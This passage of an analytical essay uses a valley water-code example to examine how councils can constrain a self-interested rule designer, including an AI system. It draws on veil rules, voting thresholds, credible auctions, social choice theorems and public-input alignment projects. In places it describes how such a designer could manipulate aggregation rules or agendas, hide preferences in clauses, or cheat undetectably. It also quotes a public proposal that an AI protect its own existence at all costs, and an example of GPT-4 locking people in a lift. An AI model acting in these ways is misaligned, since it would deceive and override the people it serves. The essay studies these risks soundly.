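If a law is hard to repeal, its makers face the kind of uncertainty about the future that Buchanan and Tullock described. George Mason used this argument at the Philadelphia convention. He told the delegates that their descendants would soon be spread through the lowest classes of society, so even selfish men should protect the poor.

Vermeule doubts that this works very well, because people care less about the distant future. Suppose a rule gives the farm owner 30 extra units of water a year for the five years before she sells the farm, then takes 10 units a year from her family for the next 45 years, when they will live in town. Over the fifty years, the family loses a net 300 units. But if she discounts future water at 10% a year, the early gains are worth about 114 units to her today and the later losses only about 61, so she will vote for the rule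 however long it lasts.

She may also expect her successors to repeal or reinterpret a law that restrains them. If so, she gains little by being moderate now. Vermeule applies this to impeachment. Republicans judging a Democratic president might be more careful if they expected Democrats to apply the same standard to a future Republican president. But if they think the Democrats will find an excuse to ignore that standard, restraint amounts to "unilateral disarmament".

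Delaying a rule can remove the designer's early gains. If the farm owner's rule can't take effect for five years, she loses the 150 units she wanted and her family still gets the bad years, so she has no reason to propose it. The US Constitution's Twenty-Seventh Amendment imposes a shorter delay on changes to the pay of members of Congress, which can't take effect until after the next election to the House of Representatives. A raise that a member votes for may therefore go to the rival who defeats her.

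That uncertainty affects mainly members who might lose. A member in a safe seat can be almost sure of getting the money, and so can most senators, because their terms last six years. In the valley, an irrigation company that expects to be there in fifty years could wait out a ten-year delay and then benefit from its advantage for the remaining forty.

Lawmakers can also undo the delay later. Under the Constitution's Emoluments Clause, members of Congress can't take a federal office during their term if Congress created the office or raised its pay during that term. Vermeule reads this as a delay, since a member can still hope to get the job afterwards but can't rely on a president's promise. When a president has wanted to appoint a member sooner, Congress has sometimes cut the pay back to its old level and treated the problem as solved. Lawyers still argue about whether this is constitutional.

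### Published reasons

The council could also make the farm owner publish a reason for every clause. That would stop any clause she can defend only by saying it helps her. People who have to argue in public tend to present their interests as principles. Jon Elster, who studied the motives of framers, called the effect of this pretence "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" and thought it changes what people can ask for.

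A principle that fits the speaker's interest perfectly looks suspicious, so she has to choose one that helps her less. Suppose the farm owner wants 12 extra units. She proposes to reward farmers who line their canals with concrete, because lining saves water. Three other farms have lined canals too, so she gets only 3 units. She still benefits, and her reason is a good one, but having to give it has reduced her gain by three-quarters. A more able designer could search for a principle that looks less self-serving and lets it keep more of what it wants.

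The speaker also has to stand by her principle later, when it may work against her. The US Supreme Court tried to avoid this in *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 decision that stopped Florida's presidential recount. The majority based its decision on equal treatment of voters, but limited its analysis to "the present circumstances". Vermeule compares this to a ticket that is good for one day only. If a council allows reasons of this sort, requiring reasons constrains speakers very little.

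### What veil rules cost

Lawmakers who are kept uncertain may know too little to make good laws. If every law took effect ten years after it passed, people would always live under laws written by legislators who knew nothing of the past decade. Vermeule accepts this point but finds it too flexible to explain much, because whatever veil rules a country had, someone could say that information mattered more where the rules were missing.

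He puts more weight on motivation. People who can't tell whether they will gain from a decision have less reason to make it. Suppose a flood wall would be worth 6 units to the farm owner and 60 to everyone else, and she would need three months to draft the rule that pays for it. If the rule took effect at once, she might do the work for her own 6 units. If it can't take effect until after she has sold the farm, she may not bother, and everyone else loses the 60.

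Vermeule uses this to explain why the US Constitution puts many more veil rules on Congress than on the president. The framers feared that legislatures would do too much. James Madison complained of constant changes in the law that speculators could exploit, while Alexander Hamilton wanted an energetic president. On this reading, the framers accepted some self-interest in the presidency so that it could get things done. The account fits the pattern, but Vermeule offers it as an interpretation of the text and doesn't measure whether uncertainty made anyone less active. He also notes that the arrangement may look backwards now that presidents and their agencies make so much law.

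The loss of motivation should be smaller for a designer that works for other reasons. Bentham would presumably have kept drafting codes however long the delay, since he wanted glory and the greatest happiness. But a veil rule would also achieve little with such a designer, because the designer would write much the same code without it.

### How many votes to require

A council can also raise the number of votes the designer's draft needs to pass. If four of seven votes are enough, four members can take water from the other three, whereas a unanimity rule prevents them from taking it from anyone who objects.

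Buchanan and Tullock weighed the harm of being outvoted against the difficulty of reaching agreement, which is why the council member described earlier chose five votes out of seven. Reaching agreement gets much harder near unanimity, because a proposer who needs every vote can't turn to someone else when one member demands large concessions.

This reasoning gives a simple majority no special status. It also suggests that the threshold should vary by subject, high for decisions that could ruin someone and low for routine business.

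Any voting threshold short of unanimity still lets the designer exploit someone. Suppose the farm owner sits on a seven-member council and needs five votes. She can pass a rule by five votes to two that takes a total of 14 units from two members, gives 1 unit to each of the other four, and leaves 10 for her.

Unanimity blocks that rule, but it favours anyone who likes things as they are. The philosopher Brian Barry, in *Political Argument* (1965), imagined five passengers in a railway compartment that the company has not marked as smoking or non-smoking. If smoking is allowed until everyone agrees to ban it, one smoker can impose smoke on the other four, while one non-smoker can stop the rest if it is banned until everyone agrees to allow it. Unanimity therefore gives the most power to whoever chose the starting point.

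The political scientist Douglas Rae quantified this objection in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969). Buchanan and Tullock had counted the harm from decisions that a person opposes. Rae also counted the times when the group fails to make a decision that the person wants. The table applies his approach to one member of a seven-member council, assuming that each of the other six is equally likely to vote for or against any proposal.

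| Votes needed | Gets her way when she wants change | Gets her way when she doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 5 | 34% | 89% | 62% |
| 6 | 11% | 98% | 55% |
| 7 | 2% | 100% | 51% |

A simple majority gives her the best average outcome and treats both wishes alike. Under unanimity she does hardly better than if the council tossed a coin. This comparison depends on the even odds and on counting an unwanted change and a missed change as equally bad. Someone who thinks taking water from her is worse than refusing her more will want a higher threshold.

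Defenders of unanimity reply that it needn't freeze the old rules, because the winners can pay the losers to agree. If old custom gives the farm owner 30 units that she values at $30,000, and the town values them at $50,000, the town could pay her $35,000 and both would be better off. But the town has to pay her only because custom happened to favour her. When Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. No unanimity rule required this, but it shows the problem with treating whatever people already have as the fair starting point.

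A designer could exploit this by getting its code passed by an ordinary majority and including a clause that requires unanimity to change it.

### Whether anyone can see the designer cheat

All these constraints assume that people can tell whether the designer is following them. Economists have studied this problem most closely in auctions. In a second-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey explained the appeal in 1961. A winner's bid doesn't affect the price she pays, so each bidder can simply bid what the item is worth to her.

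Suppose the bids are 100 and 60. The winner should pay 60, but the auctioneer tells her that the other bid was 95. She has no reason to doubt this, since 95 is a plausible bid, and the loser knows only that he lost. The auctioneer makes an extra 35, and nobody can detect the lie. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

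Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't expect to gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. They assume that she speaks to each bidder privately and wants as much money as possible. They find that when bidders' private values are independent and equally unpredictable, no auction that maximizes revenue and charges only the winner has all three properties in the table.

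| Auction | Needs only one round of sealed bids | Bidders do best by bidding their true value | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (the winner pays her own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending (the price rises until one bidder is left) | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows her own bid and would notice if she were charged a different price. Apart from technical exceptions, it is the only credible single-round auction. Its drawback is that bidders have to guess how far below their true value they can safely bid.

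The ascending auction discourages the auctioneer from cheating because a fake bid could lose her the sale. When the other bidder drops out at 60, she doesn't know that the winner would pay 100. She could invent a rival and push the price up to 70, but then the winner might drop out too. If she thinks any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a bidder who is still in at 60 has a 75% chance of accepting 70. Inventing the rival brings in 52.5 on average, which is less than the 60 she would get by being honest. The auction must also start from the best minimum price, which is 50 here. If it started lower and the other bidder dropped out at 30, she would gain on average by inventing bids up to 50. Under some technical conditions, this is the only credible auction in which bidders can safely be truthful.

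It is uncertain how much of this applies to lawmaking, and Akbarpour and Li leave other settings as an open question. If all the bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same time, the problem disappears because everyone has heard the bids and the auctioneer can't misreport them. A council that votes in public on a printed draft is in much the same position.

The problem returns when the designer collects information in private. Suppose the code says that in a drought, each farm's cut depends on how much water the other farms have offered to give up. If the designer asks each farm separately and tells each one only its own cut, the designer can take 9 units from one farm by claiming that the others offered almost nothing. Akbarpour and Li show that if even one bidder in a second-price auction keeps her bid private, the auctioneer can cheat by lying about it. The council could publish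 all the offers, but that would make every farm's business public. Alternatively, each cut could depend only on the farm's own offer, as in a first-price auction, but then farms would have a reason to offer less than they could spare.

Cryptography can help with this. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) describes a two-round auction that maximises revenue and lets bidders be truthful. The auctioneer can't profit from cheating unless she breaks standard encryption. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies auctions in which any buyer can send messages to all the others. A council could borrow either idea, but its farmers would have to trust the software or understand it.

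Hidden motives make the problem harder. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that when only the seller knows what the item costs her, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, though an ascending auction still works. A council that doesn't know what its designer wants may face a similar problem, because it can't work out which rules the designer would be tempted to break.

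A procedure may be unfair even if the designer follows it faithfully. The ascending auction is credible because its rules already earn the auctioneer as much as she could hope for. If an undetectable trick earned her more, she could have announced it as a rule from the start, so the original rules wouldn't have been the best for her. A designer that writes its own procedure might likewise keep to it because the procedure already serves the designer's interests.

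### Who writes the constraints

Whoever decides that laws must be general or that a draft needs five votes may have interests too. Posner and Vermeule's *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013) describes a mistake that legal scholars often make. A scholar argues that all officials are ambitious and seek power, then proposes that judges adopt a rule to restrain them. But judges are also officials, so if the scholar is right, they have no reason to adopt the rule unless it happens to increase their own power.

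Posner and Vermeule call this the inside/outside fallacy, because the scholar explains officials' behaviour from the outside and then advises them as if from the inside, asking what a good judge would do. Economists had made the same mistake when they assumed that governments would follow advice about the public interest, until some of them began to study officials as self-interested people. Posner and Vermeule ask only that a scholar make the same assumptions about people when proposing a solution as when describing the problem. They don't claim that officials are in fact selfish.

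The valley's council makes this mistake if it restrains the farm owner on the ground that people favour their own farms, when its members own farms too. A member with the only long canal in the valley would happily support a ban on rules that name farms, since a rule about long canals could still favour that member's farm without naming it.

Posner and Vermeule consider four ways to avoid the problem. One is to argue that the people who write the constraints do have better motives. Judges, for example, may care about their reputation for neutrality. This argument is consistent but needs evidence, and studies suggest that judges are most ideological when the stakes are high, which is when their restraint would matter most.

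Another is that people can temporarily rise above their usual motives. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has argued that an aroused public can change a constitution outside the normal channels. Posner and Vermeule ask how people manage this. If judges indulge their own opinions in court, it isn't clear why they would stop when they take part in constitutional reform as citizens.

Officials sometimes try to step outside the system just once, as the Supreme Court did when it limited *Bush v. Gore* to its own facts. Posner and Vermeule point out that if the judges feared that later officials would misuse the decision, they should also have expected those officials to ignore the instruction not to use it.

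They think the most coherent solution is to recommend only changes that serve the officials' interests. Both parties in the US Senate might accept limits on the filibuster, which lets a minority block bills, if someone could show them that deadlock hurts them both. But this leaves a reformer with little to recommend, because such advice is useful only when a change would help the officials and they haven't already noticed.

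In the valley, each farmer on the council can fear that the designer will favour some other farm, so self-interest alone might lead them all to vote for strict limits. This works only if nobody knows whose side the designer will take. A member who expects it to favour her will want the loosest limits that the others will accept. The others may not see how loose those limits are, and the designer is the one best qualified to tell them.

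## Taking the values from the people governed

Suppose the valley's council stops trying to restrain the designer's values and tells it not to use them at all. The residents will say what they want from the river, and the designer will only work out which rules achieve it. This appeals to people who need a capable designer but distrust its opinions. However, the residents disagree, so the designer needs an aggregation rule (a method for turning many people's preferences into one decision), and somebody has to choose that rule.

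### Nine ballots and three winners

Nine residents rank three drafts of the water code. Draft A leaves nothing in the river, B leaves 20 units and C leaves 40. Four residents rank them A, B, C from best to worst, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Aggregation rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The draft with the most first places wins | A, with 4 first places to C's 3 and B's 2 |
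| Runoff | The two drafts with the most first places meet in a second vote | C, which beats A by 5 to 4 |
| Pairwise majority | A draft wins if it beats each of the others in a direct vote | B, which beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 |

Each of these rules gives every resident one equal ballot, and each has sensible supporters. Plurality picks the draft that the most residents rank first. A runoff ensures that a majority backs the winner in the last vote. Pairwise majority here picks the compromise, which nobody ranks last. The choice of rule changes the whole ranking as well as the winner, since plurality orders the drafts A, C, B and pairwise majority orders them B, C, A.

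A designer that knows these ballots can therefore get whichever draft it likes by recommending the right rule. It doesn't need a voting cycle or control over the order of votes. The residents' preferences are single-peaked, so B would win any series of direct votes that included it. A designer that picked the aggregation rule could still get its preferred draft even if the council had protected itself against agenda control by sticking to one question, how much water to leave in the river.

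The council could agree on a rule before anyone sees the drafts. Like other veil rules, though, this does little to restrain a designer that can predict the rankings.

### The theorems of May and Arrow

If there are only two options, simple majority rule is a good choice for a designer who wants an even-handed method. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only method that meets four conditions. The method must produce a result, possibly a tie, whatever the votes are. It must treat voters alike, so that nothing changes if two residents swap ballots. It must treat the options alike, so that the result reverses if everyone reverses their vote. And if an option is tied or ahead and one voter then moves towards it, that option must win.

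Other methods fail at least one of these conditions. Giving the farm owner two votes doesn't treat voters alike. Requiring five votes out of seven to change a rule doesn't treat the options alike, since it favours the old rule. Declaring a tie unless everybody agrees meets both of those conditions, but an extra vote usually makes no difference.

May used "neutrality" to mean the equal treatment of options, which is narrower than neutrality between conceptions of the good. A majority vote on whether to reserve 40 units for wildlife treats "yes" and "no" alike, but if "yes" wins, one view of rivers still becomes law.

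The theorem also doesn't specify who votes or which two options they vote on. With the nine ballots above, a designer that wants C can put just A and C to a vote, and C wins fairly. It can't get A this way, because A loses to both of the others. Restricting the council to two options therefore limits the designer's influence, but the designer can still affect the result by choosing the options.

With three or more options, no method is as easy to defend. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet all of his conditions. The table gives those conditions in the form economists now generally use, each with a method that breaks it.

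| Condition | In plain words | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever rankings people hold | One that works only when preferences are single-peaked |
| Consistent ranking | The group's ranking covers all the options and never goes in a circle | Pairwise majority, which can produce a cycle |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too | A ranking that the designer fixes before the vote |
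| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two | Plurality |
| No dictator | No single voter's preferences always decide | Letting the designer's own ballot settle everything |

Arrow showed that no method meets all five when there are at least two voters and three options.

Independence is the least obvious condition, and the nine ballots show how plurality breaks it. Plurality puts A ahead of C by four first places to three. Suppose the two residents who rank the drafts B, C, A switch to C, B, A. C then has five first places and moves ahead of A, although nobody has changed how they rank A against C. A designer could exploit this by adding a draft that takes first places away from a draft it dislikes.

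Because of Arrow's theorem, a designer can't claim that fairness required its method. It has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, and which one matters least is partly a question of values. Some methods are still less arbitrary than others. Pairwise majority produces a consistent ranking on these nine ballots, and a council could reasonably use it while keeping another method ready in case a cycle appears.

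The methods Arrow considered also use only rankings. If residents could report how strongly they feel, more methods would become available. But the designer would then have to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, and residents would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Three choices before the count

Several proposals for very capable AI systems take this approach. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on it. He said that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Seth Baum replied in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that they can't avoid having one, because society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. Designers must first decide whose views to include (standing),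 how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

Baum's examples show how much depends on who has standing. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and most elections exclude them. People not yet born could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and they might have to live with what the present generation leaves. Animals can suffer under rules they had no part in making. If AI systems had standing, someone could copy them until they outvoted everyone else, but excluding them for that reason alone would resemble the way South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. In the valley, whoever draws up the electoral roll has to decide, before any vote, whether to include the people who fish the delta.

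People's values are hard to measure because people don't always have one consistent set. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, 100 units of water ten years from now are worth about 186 units today, and at an infinite rate they are worth nothing. Some of this range reflects differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the researchers' methods.

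He also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned her values by watching her would speed, while one that learned them from a questionnaire would save fuel. A farmer might tell a survey that the river should run free, then pump water from it all night. Asking what such people would want after careful reflection doesn't settle which values to use. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully from his beliefs about harm to the conclusion that people should stop having children, which would end humanity. Baum thinks reflection made Benatar's values worse, though Benatar would disagree.

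People's values are also hard to add up because people hold some values they refuse to trade off. One resident may think nobody should ever dry up a river, and another that nobody should ever stop a family watering its own land. The designer can't add up these convictions if it treats both as infinitely strong, but capping their strength misrepresents what both residents believe.

Baum argues that a designer can't leave these questions to the process. Before residents can vote on who gets to vote, for instance, somebody must decide who takes part in that vote and how to count it. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

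The same example can be read more hopefully. A process that began by excluding half the adults later included them, so a bad starting point isn't always permanent. But this took a very long time, and women could argue and march for their inclusion, which fish and people not yet born can't do.

Baum concludes that social choice is less attractive than it looks and that designers should consider building in a good ethical view instead. His argument is very strong against a designer that claims to have contributed no values of its own, but weaker against one that claims only to have contributed fewer. A complete water code contains hundreds of decisions, and a council can inspect three choices much more easily, though it has to examine them closely. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who deliberately bias the result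 and notes that they could even change who makes up the society, through fertility policy or genocide.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, a co-author of the harvesting experiments, argued in 2020 that designers of AI systems should not try to find the correct moral theory and build it in. His argument applies to any powerful designer that has to contribute something to the rules. He doubted that any existing theory is the whole truth about morality, because each main candidate either leaves too much undecided or has implications in some situations that almost nobody accepts. Even a designer that had found the truth could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument, since reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. If it built in the theory anyway, it would be imposing its values on people who reject them.

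Gabriel therefore thought the task was to find principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements. He considered those that different moral traditions already share, those people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and those they adopt through discussion and voting. He had less confidence in systems that continually add up preferences. People may want things that harm themselves or others, and, as Amartya Sen observed, people who have long gone without may learn to want little. Townspeople who grew up with water rationing might ask for less water than they need, so even a designer that added up their requests accurately would keep them short of water.

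A perfectionist can object that fairness is a moral value like any other. Gabriel starts from the idea that people are free and equal, but someone who believes that the wise should rule, or that a sacred text already contains the law, has no obvious reason to start there. Gabriel's best reply is probably that a designer that insists on the truth leaves people who disagree no choice but to submit. This will persuade those who already think domination is wrong, as most people, though not all, do.

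Fairness also may not settle which procedure to use. Plurality, runoff and pairwise majority voting all treat the nine residents as equals, but each produces a different code. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that adding up people's views can't replace moral judgement and only moves it, often to where it is harder to see.

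A fair procedure can also adopt a terrible principle. Gabriel accepted this, noting that past societies approved of serious injustices and that ours may be doing the same. He warned against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, but anyone who follows this warning has to decide which present-day beliefs are mistakes.

### A machine that designs for votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tried to have a machine design rules using values supplied by the public. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, every player received some coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. In the unequal versions, one player got 10 coins a round and the other three got as few as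 2 each.

The researchers compared three familiar rules. To see how they differ, suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and each poor player puts in both of his coins. The 11 coins grow to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
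| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins each player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. When everyone gets an equal share, players can contribute little and still benefit from what others put in, and contributions did fall over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example gets back half of what she put in, and real players in her position contributed too little to keep the fund large.

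To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to play and vote as their human players had. They then used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to train a system to design rules, scoring it by the number of votes it won from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the system's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for more money.

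| Rival | Share of votes for the system's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| A rule trained on perfectly rational simulated players | 57% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 63% |

The people in the last row were 61 former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote. The liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest to beat. In the most unequal games, where the poor players had 2 or 4 coins each, the system's rule got 47% of the vote against it, which was not reliably different from a tie.

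The winning rule was mostly liberal egalitarian, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. The system learned to punish free riders because doing so won votes, so in this respect the players supplied a value that the researchers had not written in.

But the experiment's design had already settled all three of Baum's questions. Only the four players had standing. The researchers measured their values by asking which game they would rather play again for money, when each player knew whether they were rich or poor. They combined the answers by majority, giving each player one vote however strongly they felt. The system could also redistribute only the fund, so it could not take coins that a rich player kept back, however many people might have voted for that. Koster and colleagues wrote that they wanted to avoid building in the preferences of AI researchers.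 They did avoid choosing the payout rule, but a different electorate or a vote behind a veil of ignorance might have produced another one.

The three poor voters could have used their majority to try to take everything from the one rich voter. The rule trained on rational players did roughly that, paying out mainly to the poor. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. The minority's power to withhold coins seems to have protected it more than the vote did. The town might likewise treat farmers well because it needs their food. People who fish the delta have nothing to withhold, and a designer trained to win the valley's votes would have no reason to leave them any water.

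A designer rewarded for votes may also learn to influence behaviour. In *Deep mechanism design*, when all four players started with the same number of coins, the system paid generous contributors more than their proportional share, presumably so that people would learn sooner that contributing paid off. Its rule then won more votes than the libertarian one. Contributing did pay off in this game, and the players benefited from learning that, but votes alone wouldn't reveal whether a rule had misled people.

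### Principles written by the public

The players in this game never said what they valued. Another approach is to ask people to write principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, already trained them with a list of principles, which it called a constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and later judges which of two answers follows a principle better. The company then trains the model on the results.

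*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the public version worked. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The online platform they used sorted them into groups with similar opinions, and a statement needed enough agreement within those groups to be included. The organisers then reworded those statements into the format that training required, such as "Choose the response that is more" followed by some quality.

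The organisers again make decisions before the public does. They consulted only American adults, although people everywhere use such models. The threshold favours statements that different groups can agree on, which protects minorities but also filters out many clear answers to divisive questions. The organisers also influence the result when they reword the statements, even if they try to be faithful.

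The participants also contradicted one another. One proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Someone else proposed that an AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The organisers filtered out many such statements, but He and colleagues find that conflicts remained, such as the frequent conflict between being as helpful as possible to the user and principles about safety. They point out that the organisers had no established way to tell a bad-faith proposal from a sincere but unpopular one.

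Even principles that don't conflict need someone to interpret them. In an example from He et al., GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic asked to go to the lobby, the model decided to lock them in.

To measure the problem, the researchers took 56 rules, which they had adapted from Anthropic's own constitution and not from the public one. Five language models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. The researchers calculated disagreement as entropy,

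D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges giving verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, five judges who agree score 0, a split of four to one scores 0.72, and three to two scores 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85% of conversations. The models usually preferred broad readings, but most read a rule against toxicity, racism and other harm narrowly.

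Some of this disagreement may come from the models' mistakes rather than the wording. Still, a company that trains two models on the same public principles could get different behaviour depending on which model does the judging. Similarly, a ban on "unreasonable harm to the river" would be just as vague if the valley's residents voted for it unanimously.

He and colleagues tested a remedy from law. Courts use conventions for reading statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or looking to the purpose behind them. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to use the same convention usually reduced disagreement, though the effect varied by rule. A shared convention makes judgements more consistent, but this doesn't show that they match what the public meant. Whoever picks the convention also influences the result, because a literal reading and a purposive one can give opposite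 verdicts.

### Values from existing law

A society has already settled many of its disagreements by making laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems take some of their values from those laws. A system would follow the rules that apply to a human doing the same job, such as the laws against fraud, whether or not those rules formally cover machines. The paper argues that in a democracy, law has a legitimacy that a company's own principles lack, because it comes from public institutions that people can hold to account. Courts have also tested the law in real disputes, and legislatures keep amending it.

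Law has a practical advantage over a list of slogans because it already contains both general principles and examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which is sympathetic to combining the two fields, recommends using principles and examples together, since each has its own difficulties. A designer unsure what "unreasonable harm" means could read how judges decided the valley's last thirty disputes about dams.

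But somebody still has to choose the law. Kolt and colleagues list the decisions involved, including which jurisdiction's law applies, which areas of law count and how to interpret them. If the country upstream lets farmers empty the river and the country downstream protects its fishing, the designer's rule will depend on which country's law it follows. Areas of law can also conflict, since property law may favour the old farms while environmental law protects the fish. These decisions closely resemble Baum's three, except that they concern legal systems instead of voters.

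Existing law also preserves the interests of the people who made it, as Condorcet noticed with inheritance. If the valley's oldest farmers wrote its present law, a designer that faithfully takes its values from that law will write "first to draw, first served" again.

Kolt and colleagues raise several of the hardest objections themselves. They say that a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find it harder to say what it should do about a tax law that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. Obeying such laws may make their effects worse, but choosing which laws to follow threatens the equal application of law. They suggest international human rights as a possible standard. This would reduce the designer's discretion but not remove it, because people also disagree about what those rights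 require.

Law also covers only a small part of what a community values, so Kolt and colleagues treat it as a minimum standard. This limits its use for a lawgiver in particular, because a designer writing a new water code most needs guidance on questions that existing law has never answered. Legislators also wrote most laws with human limits in mind. They assumed that police would miss some offences and that a driver rushing to hospital might break the speed limit, so perfect obedience could produce results that nobody intended.

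The legal theorist Scott Veitch raises a broader doubt in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), where he argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond what law can control. Legal rules apply to persons who can intend things and fear punishment, and in his view applying them to algorithms is a category mistake. He was writing about holding AI to account, before Kolt and colleagues made their proposal. They can answer part of his argument, because they want developers to build compliance into a system so that it needn't fear punishment. That answer depends on reliable training that someone outside the company can check. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also treats legal alignment as a promising field, but calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

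The proposal has a special problem when the AI system also writes the law. Legislators already use AI to help draft bills, and Kolt and colleagues worry that systems could write the law meant to govern them. In the valley, the designer's first code would become part of the existing law. If the council then asked for a second code based on the community's own values, the designer would find its earlier preferences in that law and could honestly report them as the law of the valley.

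## Consent and later revision

A draft binds nobody until it is enacted, whatever values it contains. Under ratification, the people the rules will govern vote on the finished draft before it takes effect. The designer can then propose laws but not make them, and Rousseau set the same limit. Massachusetts towns rejected a proposed state constitution by a large majority in 1778 and accepted a different one two years later.

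Voters only have to decide whether they would rather have the draft than go without it. They can do this without understanding the designer's motives or finding the clause where it hid a preference. A yes vote is therefore weak evidence of what they wanted.

### What a yes vote reveals

Suppose the valley still has to decide only how much water to leave in the river, on a scale from 0 to 10 where each point is 10 units of water. The present rule leaves none, so the status quo is 0. The median voter wants 4, and everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The designer wants 10 and can make one take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

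The median voter's ideal is 4 points from the status quo, so she will accept any proposal less than 4 points past her ideal. The designer proposes just under 8 and wins. The river gets almost twice what the median voter wanted, and she is hardly better off. If the designer had wanted 6, it could have proposed that and won.

This is the setter model from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*. If the status quo q is below the median voter's ideal m, the designer can win approval for anything between q and 2m − q. In the table, m stays at 4 and the existing rule q varies.

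| Existing rule | Median voter accepts anything up to | A designer that wants 10 gets about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Nothing else | 4 |

The designer gets the most of what it wants when the old rules are worst. Countries often write constitutions after a war or a revolution, when going without one looks frightening, so voters tend to have the least bargaining power when the stakes are highest.

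A large majority isn't much reassurance either. Suppose nine residents have ideals of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8. Against a status quo of 0, a draft at 1 wins by eight votes to one. A draft at 4, the median voter's ideal, wins by six to two, with one resident indifferent. A draft just under 8 wins by five to four. In this example, drafts that change less win larger majorities.

The voters in this example know exactly what the draft would do. Lupia (1992) showed that when one person controls the agenda, voters who are at all uncertain can end up choosing between the status quo and that person's favourite policy. The designer moderated its proposal from 10 to 8 only because the median voter could tell the difference, and moderating would win it no votes if she couldn't.

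Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, including giving the designer a monopoly on proposals and only one chance to make them. Further chances don't necessarily help the voters, even though they could hold out for a better offer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can keep making proposals, each adapted to whatever the last vote left in place. She gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, although the voters look ahead and she can't make binding promises about later proposals. The result depends on a condition that holds in many problems with several dimensions, including how to divide something among several groups, so it could apply to a whole water code, though not to the single line, which is too simple.

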